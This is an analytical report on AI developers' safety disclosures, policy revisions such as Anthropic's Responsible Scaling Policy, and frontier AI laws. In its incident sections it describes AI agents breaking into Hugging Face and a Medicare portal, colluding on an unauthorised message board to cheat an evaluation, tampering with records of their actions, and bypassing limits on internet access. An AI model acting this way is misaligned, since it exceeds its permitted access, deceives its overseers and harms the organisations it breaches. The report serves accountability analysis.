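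Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the April card "meager", according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*. Other experts quoted in Dataconomy's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025) said the card contained too little information to check Google's safety promises. They added that Google had last published tests for dangerous capabilities in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February. In August 2025, a group of British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust (Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025)). By then, Google had said that it gave the model to the UK's AI Security Institute only after the launch.

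Google said that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". It could defend this on the wording, because the White House text set no deadline for reports and Google had released the model as a preview. But the delay defeated much of the promise's purpose, because anyone could use the preview and the public faced whatever risks it carried before Google had described them.

The promise did give critics a standard to quote. Google published its card a week after Fortune's article, but may already have been preparing it. Google had also just announced Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, without a report, and Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's, according to Fortune.

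By August 2026 Google was publishing model cards even for small and specialised models, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. However, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the date the company last updated each card, so readers can't tell from it whether a card came out with its model.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

A system card describes a model at release, but the risks can change afterwards. Users may discover new ways to misuse the model, or the developer may hand more of its own work to an unreleased model. Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. According to GovAI, these reports cover all the models Anthropic has released, as well as internal models that it decides pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

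Risk Reports and system cards both describe threats, test results and safeguards, but in a Risk Report Anthropic must also judge the overall risk. For example, if three tests each leave some doubt about whether a model is safe, Anthropic has to say how much danger remains given all three results and its safeguards, whereas a company can just list the results in a system card.

The practice grew out of a promise Anthropic made when it launched Claude Opus 4.5. Because it was hard to tell whether its models had crossed a capability threshold, the company said it would report on the risk of sabotage by any future model that was clearly more capable. It kept that promise for Opus 4.6, though it published an "external-facing version" rather than the original.

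Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers what the company may redact and how it selects outside reviewers and gives them access. These reviewers can object to redactions whose contents ordinary readers can only guess at. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expects the company's Risk Reports to have some influence on its choices. So far there is no public example of Anthropic delaying a launch or adding a safeguard because of something it learned while writing one.

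Coverage of internal models could matter most. Unreleased models took part in two of the main security incidents of 2026, and a system card would not have covered those models. But Anthropic decides for itself which internal models are risky enough to include.

### The attack on Hugging Face

AI companies had to report on a different subject in 2026, when their models broke into other organisations' computers.

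| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Who told the public first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Anthropic, 30 July |
| OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | Australia's government, 24 September |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI had worked out who was responsible. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during an evaluation, and it moved to contain them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, says the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company had never intended to release.

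OpenAI's account ran to 37 pages. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Three investigators had spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been working separately, had used an unauthorised message board. They also found that the agents had worked together for days on ways to cheat in the evaluation and had tried to tamper with records of what they had done.

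OpenAI admitted in its own report that it had missed several warning signs in the weeks before the attack and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop reported that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged more than two months earlier. But, as the commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complained, OpenAI quoted almost none of the agents' reasoning and did not explain what its employees had been thinking, so readers did not learn why staff had failed to act on the warnings.

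The outside investigators were also limited in the dates they covered. Greenblatt says that OpenAI defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers dates from 26 June. Both periods start well after the behaviour first appeared, so the public depends mainly on OpenAI for the earlier history.

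OpenAI could also redact the outside report. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. A commenter on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* posted to the forum LessWrong replied that OpenAI could also refuse access next time, which gives investigators a reason to be gentle. METR can vouch for what OpenAI deleted, but it is harder for anyone to know whether the hope of being invited back softened the report.

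### Anthropic's disclosure in July

On 30 July, two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured evaluations. The Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) lists the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. The evaluations went back to April, so the public may have learned of the earliest breach about three months after it happened.

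The timing suggests that the attack on Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to check its own evaluations, or to publish something it already knew. A company may also find it easier to admit a failure when a rival is in the news for a similar one. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

### The Australian Medicare portal

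OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), the agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI found it in a review of old training and evaluation runs that it began after the Hugging Face incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at a public address for reporting security flaws.

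Australia therefore learned of the breach after 84 days. OpenAI apparently didn't know about it for about the first 55 days, but it knew for at least the last 29 and had not told the agency. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a full account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. An early warning would have been useful even without the details, because the flaw that let the agent in was still there.

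The Australian government was also slow. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents a minister released on 23 November. Staff at Services Australia first saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, but the prime minister's office heard nothing until 19 September. A security official also planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach "without mutual agreement", which suggests that victims, like companies, can have reasons to delay disclosure.

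The Australian government announced the breach on 24 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, and the government opened an investigation, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government has since set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the breach has strengthened its case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

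By 18 September OpenAI had set itself deadlines for such reports, according to a ministerial employee's email quoted by Information Age. OpenAI would report incidents that were "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. A limit of twelve business days counted from 12 August would have made the Medicare breach public by 28 August, nearly four weeks before the government announced it. It is easy to check whether OpenAI meets a deadline once the period has begun, but OpenAI decides which category an incident belongs in.

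### Whether disclosure led to the training pauses

Both companies stopped some of their work after these incidents. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

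On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around limits on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, so OpenAI stopped that training run. By 25 September the company had said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that the 20 September incident triggered this broader pause. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to OpenAI's disclosure, hours earlier, that its agents had probed American government websites during the summer.

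The companies had good reason to pause even if nobody outside had known about the incidents. A developer that can't keep its agents contained risks another break-in every time it runs them. Anthropic stopped the kind of work in which its models had broken out, as one would expect from a company trying to fix the fault. OpenAI paused in August, before it published its full report, so reactions to that report can't have caused the pause.

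But the earlier warning signs at OpenAI had not led to a comparable pause. Its staff had missed some and not acted on others. By late July the agents had attacked another company and that company had told the public, so this comparison can't show whether the harm or the publicity led OpenAI to act.

The Medicare breach is more revealing. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August but started its largest planned run on 28 August, when Australia still didn't know about the breach. It announced the broader pause within about a day of the Australian government's announcement. Knowing about the breach privately had not been enough to keep the run on hold. But OpenAI may have believed in August that its new safeguards were adequate, and the event of 20 September gave it fresh evidence that they weren't.

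Most likely, the incidents started the pauses and publicity made them broader, or at least harder to end quietly. OpenAI may also have acted partly because it knew it would soon have to describe its response in public, in which case the report influenced its conduct before it was published.

OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. After announcing the broader pause, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than eight weeks after the announcement. The release doesn't show when training resumed, because OpenAI may have done much of the work on the new model before the pause.

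OpenAI could help settle the question by publishing when it found each of the other incidents that its review uncovered, when it told the victim, when it told the public and when it made any change in its work. If the changes usually came soon after discovery, the incidents themselves were probably enough to prompt them. If they came only once publication was near, disclosure probably mattered more.

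## What happens when a company rewrites its own promise

A developer that writes its own safety policy can also rewrite it, even just before the policy would require something expensive. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a well-documented example. Anthropic published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and it keeps the old ones online and logs its changes.

### From the first version to version 2.2

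The 2023 version allowed one exception to the pause commitment. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would consult governments first and say clearly what it was giving up. A commercial rival releasing a model with weak safeguards would hardly have counted as such an emergency.

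In version 2.0, released in October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to cover what rivals did. If another developer had passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, reasoning that its model would then add little to the danger. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

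At the same time, Anthropic reported four ways it had fallen short of the first version. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month limit. It had changed its autonomy tests without updating the policy, though an ambiguous passage may have required an update. Some tests left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it try several times. In one field, the tests weren't designed to confirm the safety margin the policy called for.

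Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it deserves some credit for disclosing them. But it responded to three of the four at least partly by changing the rule. It lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, clarified the ambiguous passage, and replaced the specific safety margin with a more general requirement. It said the three-month cycle had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over better ones, which is believable. But a company that extends a deadline it missed can pass its next review without working any faster.

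Some changes made the policy stricter. From version 2.0, Anthropic had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of only running a list of tests chosen in advance. In a March 2025 update, it added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, but dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one.

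Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards. The earlier ASL-3 security standard explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. That may be right, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic narrowed the standard because the old one was stricter than necessary or because the company couldn't have met it by launch day.

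### Version 3.0 and later changes

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that commitment in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic now keeps one list of precautions it plans to take regardless of what its competitors do, and another of precautions it thinks the whole industry should take. For AI that could dramatically speed up AI research, the industry list includes making a strong argument that even a malicious employee with full access would get little help from the models in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic's own list consists of security research, monitoring, tests and reports, which it could complete without showing that they are enough. It says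 it "cannot commit" to following the industry list unilaterally.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
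- **Its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good.

Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to.

The four revisions between April and July 2026 were smaller. Anthropic twice rewrote the definition of its AI-research threshold. It let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its directors, request outside reviews of its Risk Reports. It had promised to show the full reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, but now promises to show them to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a lightly redacted copy. It also promised to disclose every redaction in the public version.

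Anthropic can quickly change the policy again. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect but needn't give advance notice. Version 3.4, from July, was still current in mid-November, although UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reported that Anthropic was considering another update to preserve human control over its models' development.

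### How other developers' promises depend on rivals

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also took account of competitors in the frameworks they published in 2025.

| Policy | When competitors can change what the company does | What it must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state | Consult governments and state the compromises |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation |
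| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards | Confirm this, announce the change, judge that it adds no meaningful risk, and stay more protective than that developer |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Others across the field don't adopt similar measures | No set procedure |
| Meta, February 2025 | A rival's model already offers the same dangerous help, so Meta's doesn't "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | Nothing, since its model may not have crossed the threshold |
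| Anthropic, February 2026 | It isn't clearly ahead, and not all its competitors are clearly careful | Explain its reasoning in a Risk Report, with the approval of the board and the trust if the comparison with rivals plays a major part |

Of the other three companies' clauses, OpenAI's is the most demanding because it sets a minimum: OpenAI has to remain more careful than its rival. But that minimum depends on how careful the rival is, so it offers little protection if the rival has almost no safeguards.

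In 2024 Anthropic promised to pause, and could relax that promise only if it found that a rival was being reckless. Under its 2026 policy, it must delay only if it has clear evidence that no rival is close, or strong evidence that all of them are careful. If it can't tell what its rivals are doing, it may now continue, whereas the 2024 promise would have stood. Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to know whether either of the 2026 conditions is met.

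### The race as a two-company game

Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to pause until a safeguard is ready. The numbers are invented and represent how much each company values the result, with Company A's first.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both continue and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

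An unconditional promise doesn't solve the problem, because if A promises to pause whatever happens and B believes it, B can continue and collect 4. If A instead promises to pause only if B does, B has to choose between both pausing, worth 3, and both continuing, worth 1, so B has a reason to pause.

This works only if B trusts A. Once B has paused, A could get 4 by breaking its promise. Suppose B thinks A will keep its promise with probability *q*. Pausing is worth 3*q* to B on average, compared with the 1 it gets if both continue, so B will pause only if *q* is above one third. Each company must also be able to see whether the other has paused.

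A conditional promise becomes weaker as the number of competitors grows. Suppose Anthropic has four relevant competitors, and each independently has an 80% chance of being clearly careful enough. The chance that all four are is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If even one is not, Anthropic no longer has to delay under its second promise. If the others have made similar promises, they may not have to delay either, and all five companies could continue without breaking a promise.

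### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic's main defence is that a company that pauses alone may not make the world safer. It argues that if it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

Whether Anthropic is right depends on how its rivals would respond to a pause. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic's work creates a 1% chance of disaster and a rival's creates a 4% chance, for a total of about 5%. If Anthropic stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to 4%. If the rival then relaxes its precautions and its risk rises to 5.5%, the pause has made things worse. If the rival is under less pressure to compete and slows down, its risk might fall to 3%. Nobody has tested how rivals would respond, so people who disagree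 about the pause commitment are largely relying on different guesses.

Anthropic also argues that a company acting alone could not keep some of the old promises. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible" and said it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined its later safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. The difficulty of reaching that level of security is a good reason not to promise it, but a weaker reason to drop the promise to pause, because the pause was meant for when the security wasn't ready.

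Holden Karnofsky, who popularised if-then commitments and now works at Anthropic, argues that the old policy gave everyone involved a motive to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had could have meant stopping the company's main work. He suggests that staff may be more honest about the risk if a declaration has less drastic consequences.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers described such changes as "moving goalposts". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, was concerned about trust and about the people who had relied on the promise. An engineer may have turned down another job because of it, and an official may have thought a law was less urgent, and neither can undo that decision.

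Anthropic's chief executive gives some support to the point about reliance in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he writes that many of the company's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice (Amodei, 2026). If the pause commitment was that practice for some of them, Anthropic benefited from it for more than two years and withdrew it before keeping it required much sacrifice. But the company had always said it would update the policy, so readers could expect the details to change, though they had less reason to expect it to drop the central promise.

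The loss of trust also matters to Anthropic's new approach, because its second promise to delay works as an incentive only if rivals believe Anthropic will keep it. In the game above, withdrawing one promise under competitive pressure lowers *q* for the next one.

Williams and Freund of GovAI find both gains and losses in version 3.0. Anthropic now has to publish Risk Reports, some of them subject to outside review, but it no longer has to pause. Anyone who believed Anthropic really would pause has lost an important protection, while someone who always expected it to drop the promise when the time came has lost little and gained some information.

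The criticism became louder as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement that began "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of retreating from its commitments. Two Nobel laureates and co-founders of Hugging Face and xAI signed it, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. Anthropic's shares began trading the next day after a record-breaking offering, and the company ended the day worth $1.75 trillion, according to WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. Investors clearly didn't see the removal of the pause commitment as a reason to stay away, though they might have paid more or less if Anthropic had kept it.

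### A threshold met in November

Karnofsky's argument about motives was soon partly tested. Anthropic considers its AI-research threshold met if AI could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it sees or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal pace and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November the company told them it had met it, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

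Under version 2.2, meeting a similar threshold would have required safeguards stronger than ASL-3, and Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy such models without them. By November, declaring the threshold met mainly committed the company to projects and reports. Anthropic declared it met once doing so was less burdensome, and before the evidence was conclusive, as Karnofsky's argument would predict.

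But Anthropic had other reasons to be candid. Five days earlier, METR had published a review of the company's internal data. METR calculated that figures in an unredacted Anthropic report implied progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. It thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. A company selling shares also takes a legal risk if it leaves out important information.

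On 8 July, one week before METR's date, Anthropic revised the threshold to specify that it would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of runaway acceleration. A sceptic could say that Anthropic was moving the threshold as its models approached it. The November declaration counts against that view, since Anthropic said it had crossed even the revised threshold.

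Outsiders still can't check the declaration. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, and found no announcement outside the filing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the company's heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check. He promised a report on Anthropic's compliance with its own policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

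On 30 November, Anthropic did something close to what its old policy had promised. Amodei announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* also reports that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic will have to wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve later ones.

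So Anthropic delayed training without a public promise that clearly required it. It would have struggled to invoke its promise for when it is ahead, which requires clear evidence that no competitor is close, because OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra that month. Amodei said the company had acted proactively and not because of an incident. Anthropic was also under pressure from METR's findings, critics and its own staff. The delay shows that a company can hold back without a commitment to pause, but it doesn't show that the old commitment was useless, because the old policy might have made Anthropic wait until specific safeguards were ready, however long that took.

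The episode also complicates the case for version 3.0. Anthropic evidently thinks that slowing down alone, at least for six weeks, can do some good. Amodei still calls an outright pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. He recommends waiting 60 to 90 days between building a frontier model and using it to improve other models, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for now. As in its policy, Anthropic asks more of the industry than it will do alone. Mowshowitz doubts that competitors would become safe enough even if they copied Anthropic, whose standard he calls "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

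On the day the shares began trading, Amodei also promised that Anthropic would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence" that it is safe. Unlike the 2023 commitment, which referred to written safeguards, this new promise depends on how confident Anthropic feels.

### The Roadmap and its results

Anthropic has replaced its pause commitment with the self-graded goals of its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026), each with a target date. The Roadmap and the archive in *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026) show what had happened to the eight original goals by 19 October 2026.

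| Goal set in February 2026 | Target date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Marked complete on 2 April, with two under way |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Completed on 29 March |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Marked complete on 8 July |
| Check systematically that Claude's training and behaviour match its constitution, Anthropic's published account of how Claude should behave | 1 October 2026 | Dropped on 19 October, partly achieved |
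| Get past its own safeguards more effectively than outside testers can | 1 January 2027 | Marked complete on 6 October |
| Investigate misuse automatically, starting with cyberattacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Make most of a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open, with two areas added in October |

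Anthropic therefore marked four of the eight goals complete, dropped one and left three open. It labelled none of them missed.

The two April goals were easy to meet because they involved starting projects and writing a report, and Anthropic had said it was highly confident of meeting both. The harder work came later, including a security project to build a small prototype of Anthropic's systems under extreme security, with measures such as isolated networks. The first phase was due on 15 May, but on 5 May Anthropic moved the date to 30 September to free people for more urgent security work. In October it called the project "broadly achieved" but noted that it had not focused on the physical security controls mentioned in the goal.

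The goal on Claude's constitution shows how much the choice of label matters. Anthropic had promised to test its arguments about Claude's safety thoroughly, and later said it had not done so as extensively as intended. It also checked a sample of its training data, as promised, but stopped doing so routinely after the check found nothing its existing reviews hadn't already caught. Anthropic labeled the goal "retired" 18 days after it was due. Another grader might have recorded a partial failure, or praised Anthropic for ending a useless procedure. The Roadmap now has no dated goal for alignment, one of the four areas it is meant to cover.

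Anthropic had expected to finish most of the original goals by the time AI could dramatically speed up research, which it thought might happen in early 2027. It declared its research threshold met in November 2026, when it still had until January to complete its central records and until July to make most of its security improvements. Because the Roadmap sets deadlines by calendar date, reaching the threshold early did not bring them forward, as it would have under an old-style if-then commitment.

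### What self-graded success can show

The Roadmap's best result came from its goal on internal red-teaming. Anthropic already paid outsiders to find "jailbreaks", ways of getting past the classifiers that block help with dangerous weapons. In February it set out to build its own method that could match or beat the outsiders' combined findings, and said it was only moderately confident it would succeed.

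Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with reward programmes that had run from April to September. The comparison paired each of eight questions with three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission on 23 of the 24 pairs and equalled it on the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the people had taken weeks or months. Anthropic marked the goal complete almost three months early.

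That is much better evidence than a statement that the company takes red-teaming seriously. Anthropic had published the goal, the date and the general test in advance, and it reported figures that an informed reader can question. For example, the goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the reported comparison covered only biological ones. The goal also referred to the outsiders' combined findings, but a system can beat the best submission on each question and still miss weaknesses that weaker submissions exposed.

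Nobody outside Anthropic can answer those questions yet, because the company designed the comparison, ran it and judged the result. It plans to publish more detail. Even a perfect result would show only that the company can find weaknesses in its safeguards, and users become safer only when it fixes those weaknesses.

A company that sets its own goals also decides how hard they are. Anthropic wants its goals to be "ambitious, yet achievable", but when it meets one, outsiders can't easily tell whether it worked hard or chose an easy target. Anthropic added two goals in October that illustrate the problem. One is to publish a proposal on outside evaluators by 15 December. The other is to publish proposals on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, or explain why it decided not to, so Anthropic can meet this goal without proposing anything.

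The archive makes it harder for Anthropic to weaken a goal unnoticed. It shows the original wording beside each change, so anyone can see that the date moved from May to September. Anthropic says it will try to avoid making a goal less ambitious simply because it can't achieve it, but outsiders have to take the company's word for why a goal changed.

The grades also can't show whether Anthropic would have done the work without announcing it. Better red-teaming protects its business as well as the public, and its models were becoming much better at this kind of task anyway. After finishing its report on customers' data, Anthropic began a major project to change how it keeps the data, but it set no public deadline because it thought its internal processes would provide enough pressure without one.

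Anthropic says the November delay let it move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The Roadmap had called for major security improvements since February, but not for a delay in training. The public goal may have helped Anthropic decide how to use those weeks, but the staff became available because the company put off building the next model.

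## What law and outside inspection add to a promise

Anthropic grades its own Roadmap goals and can drop one without anyone's permission. Companies have less freedom with their frontier safety frameworks. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can sue one that doesn't.

### How California made frameworks binding

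The law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), places its main duties on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and took in more than $500 million in the previous year (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model might do so by helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

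Suppose a developer's framework promises outside testers four weeks with every new model, and the developer gives them one. Before 2026 it would have broken its word but probably no law. SB 53 now applies at several points:

1. The developer has to have a public framework, which must cover ten subjects. They include the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of models used only internally.
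2. Having written "four weeks", it has to allow four weeks.
3. When it releases the model, it has to summarise its risk assessments, the part outside evaluators played and the other steps it took to follow the framework. It can do this in a system card.
4. If the summary gives the impression that the testers had their four weeks, the developer has also made a misleading statement about its compliance, which is a separate violation.
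5. The attorney general, and nobody else, can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 excuses a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The law has no such exception for failing to follow the framework, though the penalty depends on how serious the violation was.

The company still writes the framework, so it can promise one week instead of four. It can also change the framework without advance notice, though it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A company that wants to skip a test can apparently relax the rule first and explain why afterwards.

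The maximum penalty for one violation, $1 million, is small for companies of this size. It is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered, and a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in that much in under eleven minutes. In the earlier cost model, breaking the promise was worth $2 billion, or 2,000 times the maximum. How much a company could owe therefore depends heavily on how courts count violations. A skipped test might count as one violation, or as one for every model released without it. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

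SB 53 probably has more effect through the other terms in that model. The attorney general can demand documents that no journalist could get, which raises the chance of exposure. A court's finding would also mean that customers and investors would not have to judge a disputed accusation themselves.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

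The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if someone is hurt or killed. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

SB 53 would probably not have required OpenAI to report its agent's break-in to Australia's Medicare portal, because the agent hurt nobody. There is a stronger case that the law would have required a report of the attack on Hugging Face, since the agents had tried to tamper with records of what they had done. Even then, OpenAI would have had to tell the state of California but not the victim. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, though from 2027 the state will publish anonymised totals once a year.

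SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. If one of them shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company, which holds the records, has to prove that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. It must do so by "clear and convincing evidence", which is a demanding standard.

But the protection covers only what employees tell the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, not what they tell journalists or outside evaluators. Two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 were in dispute with the company over conversations with METR or an outside researcher. This part of the law would give them little help with those conversations, though other California whistleblower rules might help.

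### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have copied most of California's SB 53. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), considers the three laws a de facto national standard because developers will offer their best models in those states, as they do elsewhere.

| Law | Starts | Main addition to California's rules | Maximum penalty |
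|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | A dedicated state office | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in January 2028 | A yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act | Duties in August 2025, fines a year later | Criteria for what a framework must contain | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

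**New York** requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles the ten subjects, while California's law does not include those words. Developers must also report critical incidents within 72 hours and pay for a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The legislature amended the law to bring it closer to California's and cut the penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

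**Illinois** is the first state to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill had wide support, passing the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5 (LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026)). The terms of the audit are in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*:

- **Who inspects.** The developer hires a third party with experience of using experts in frontier-model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other.
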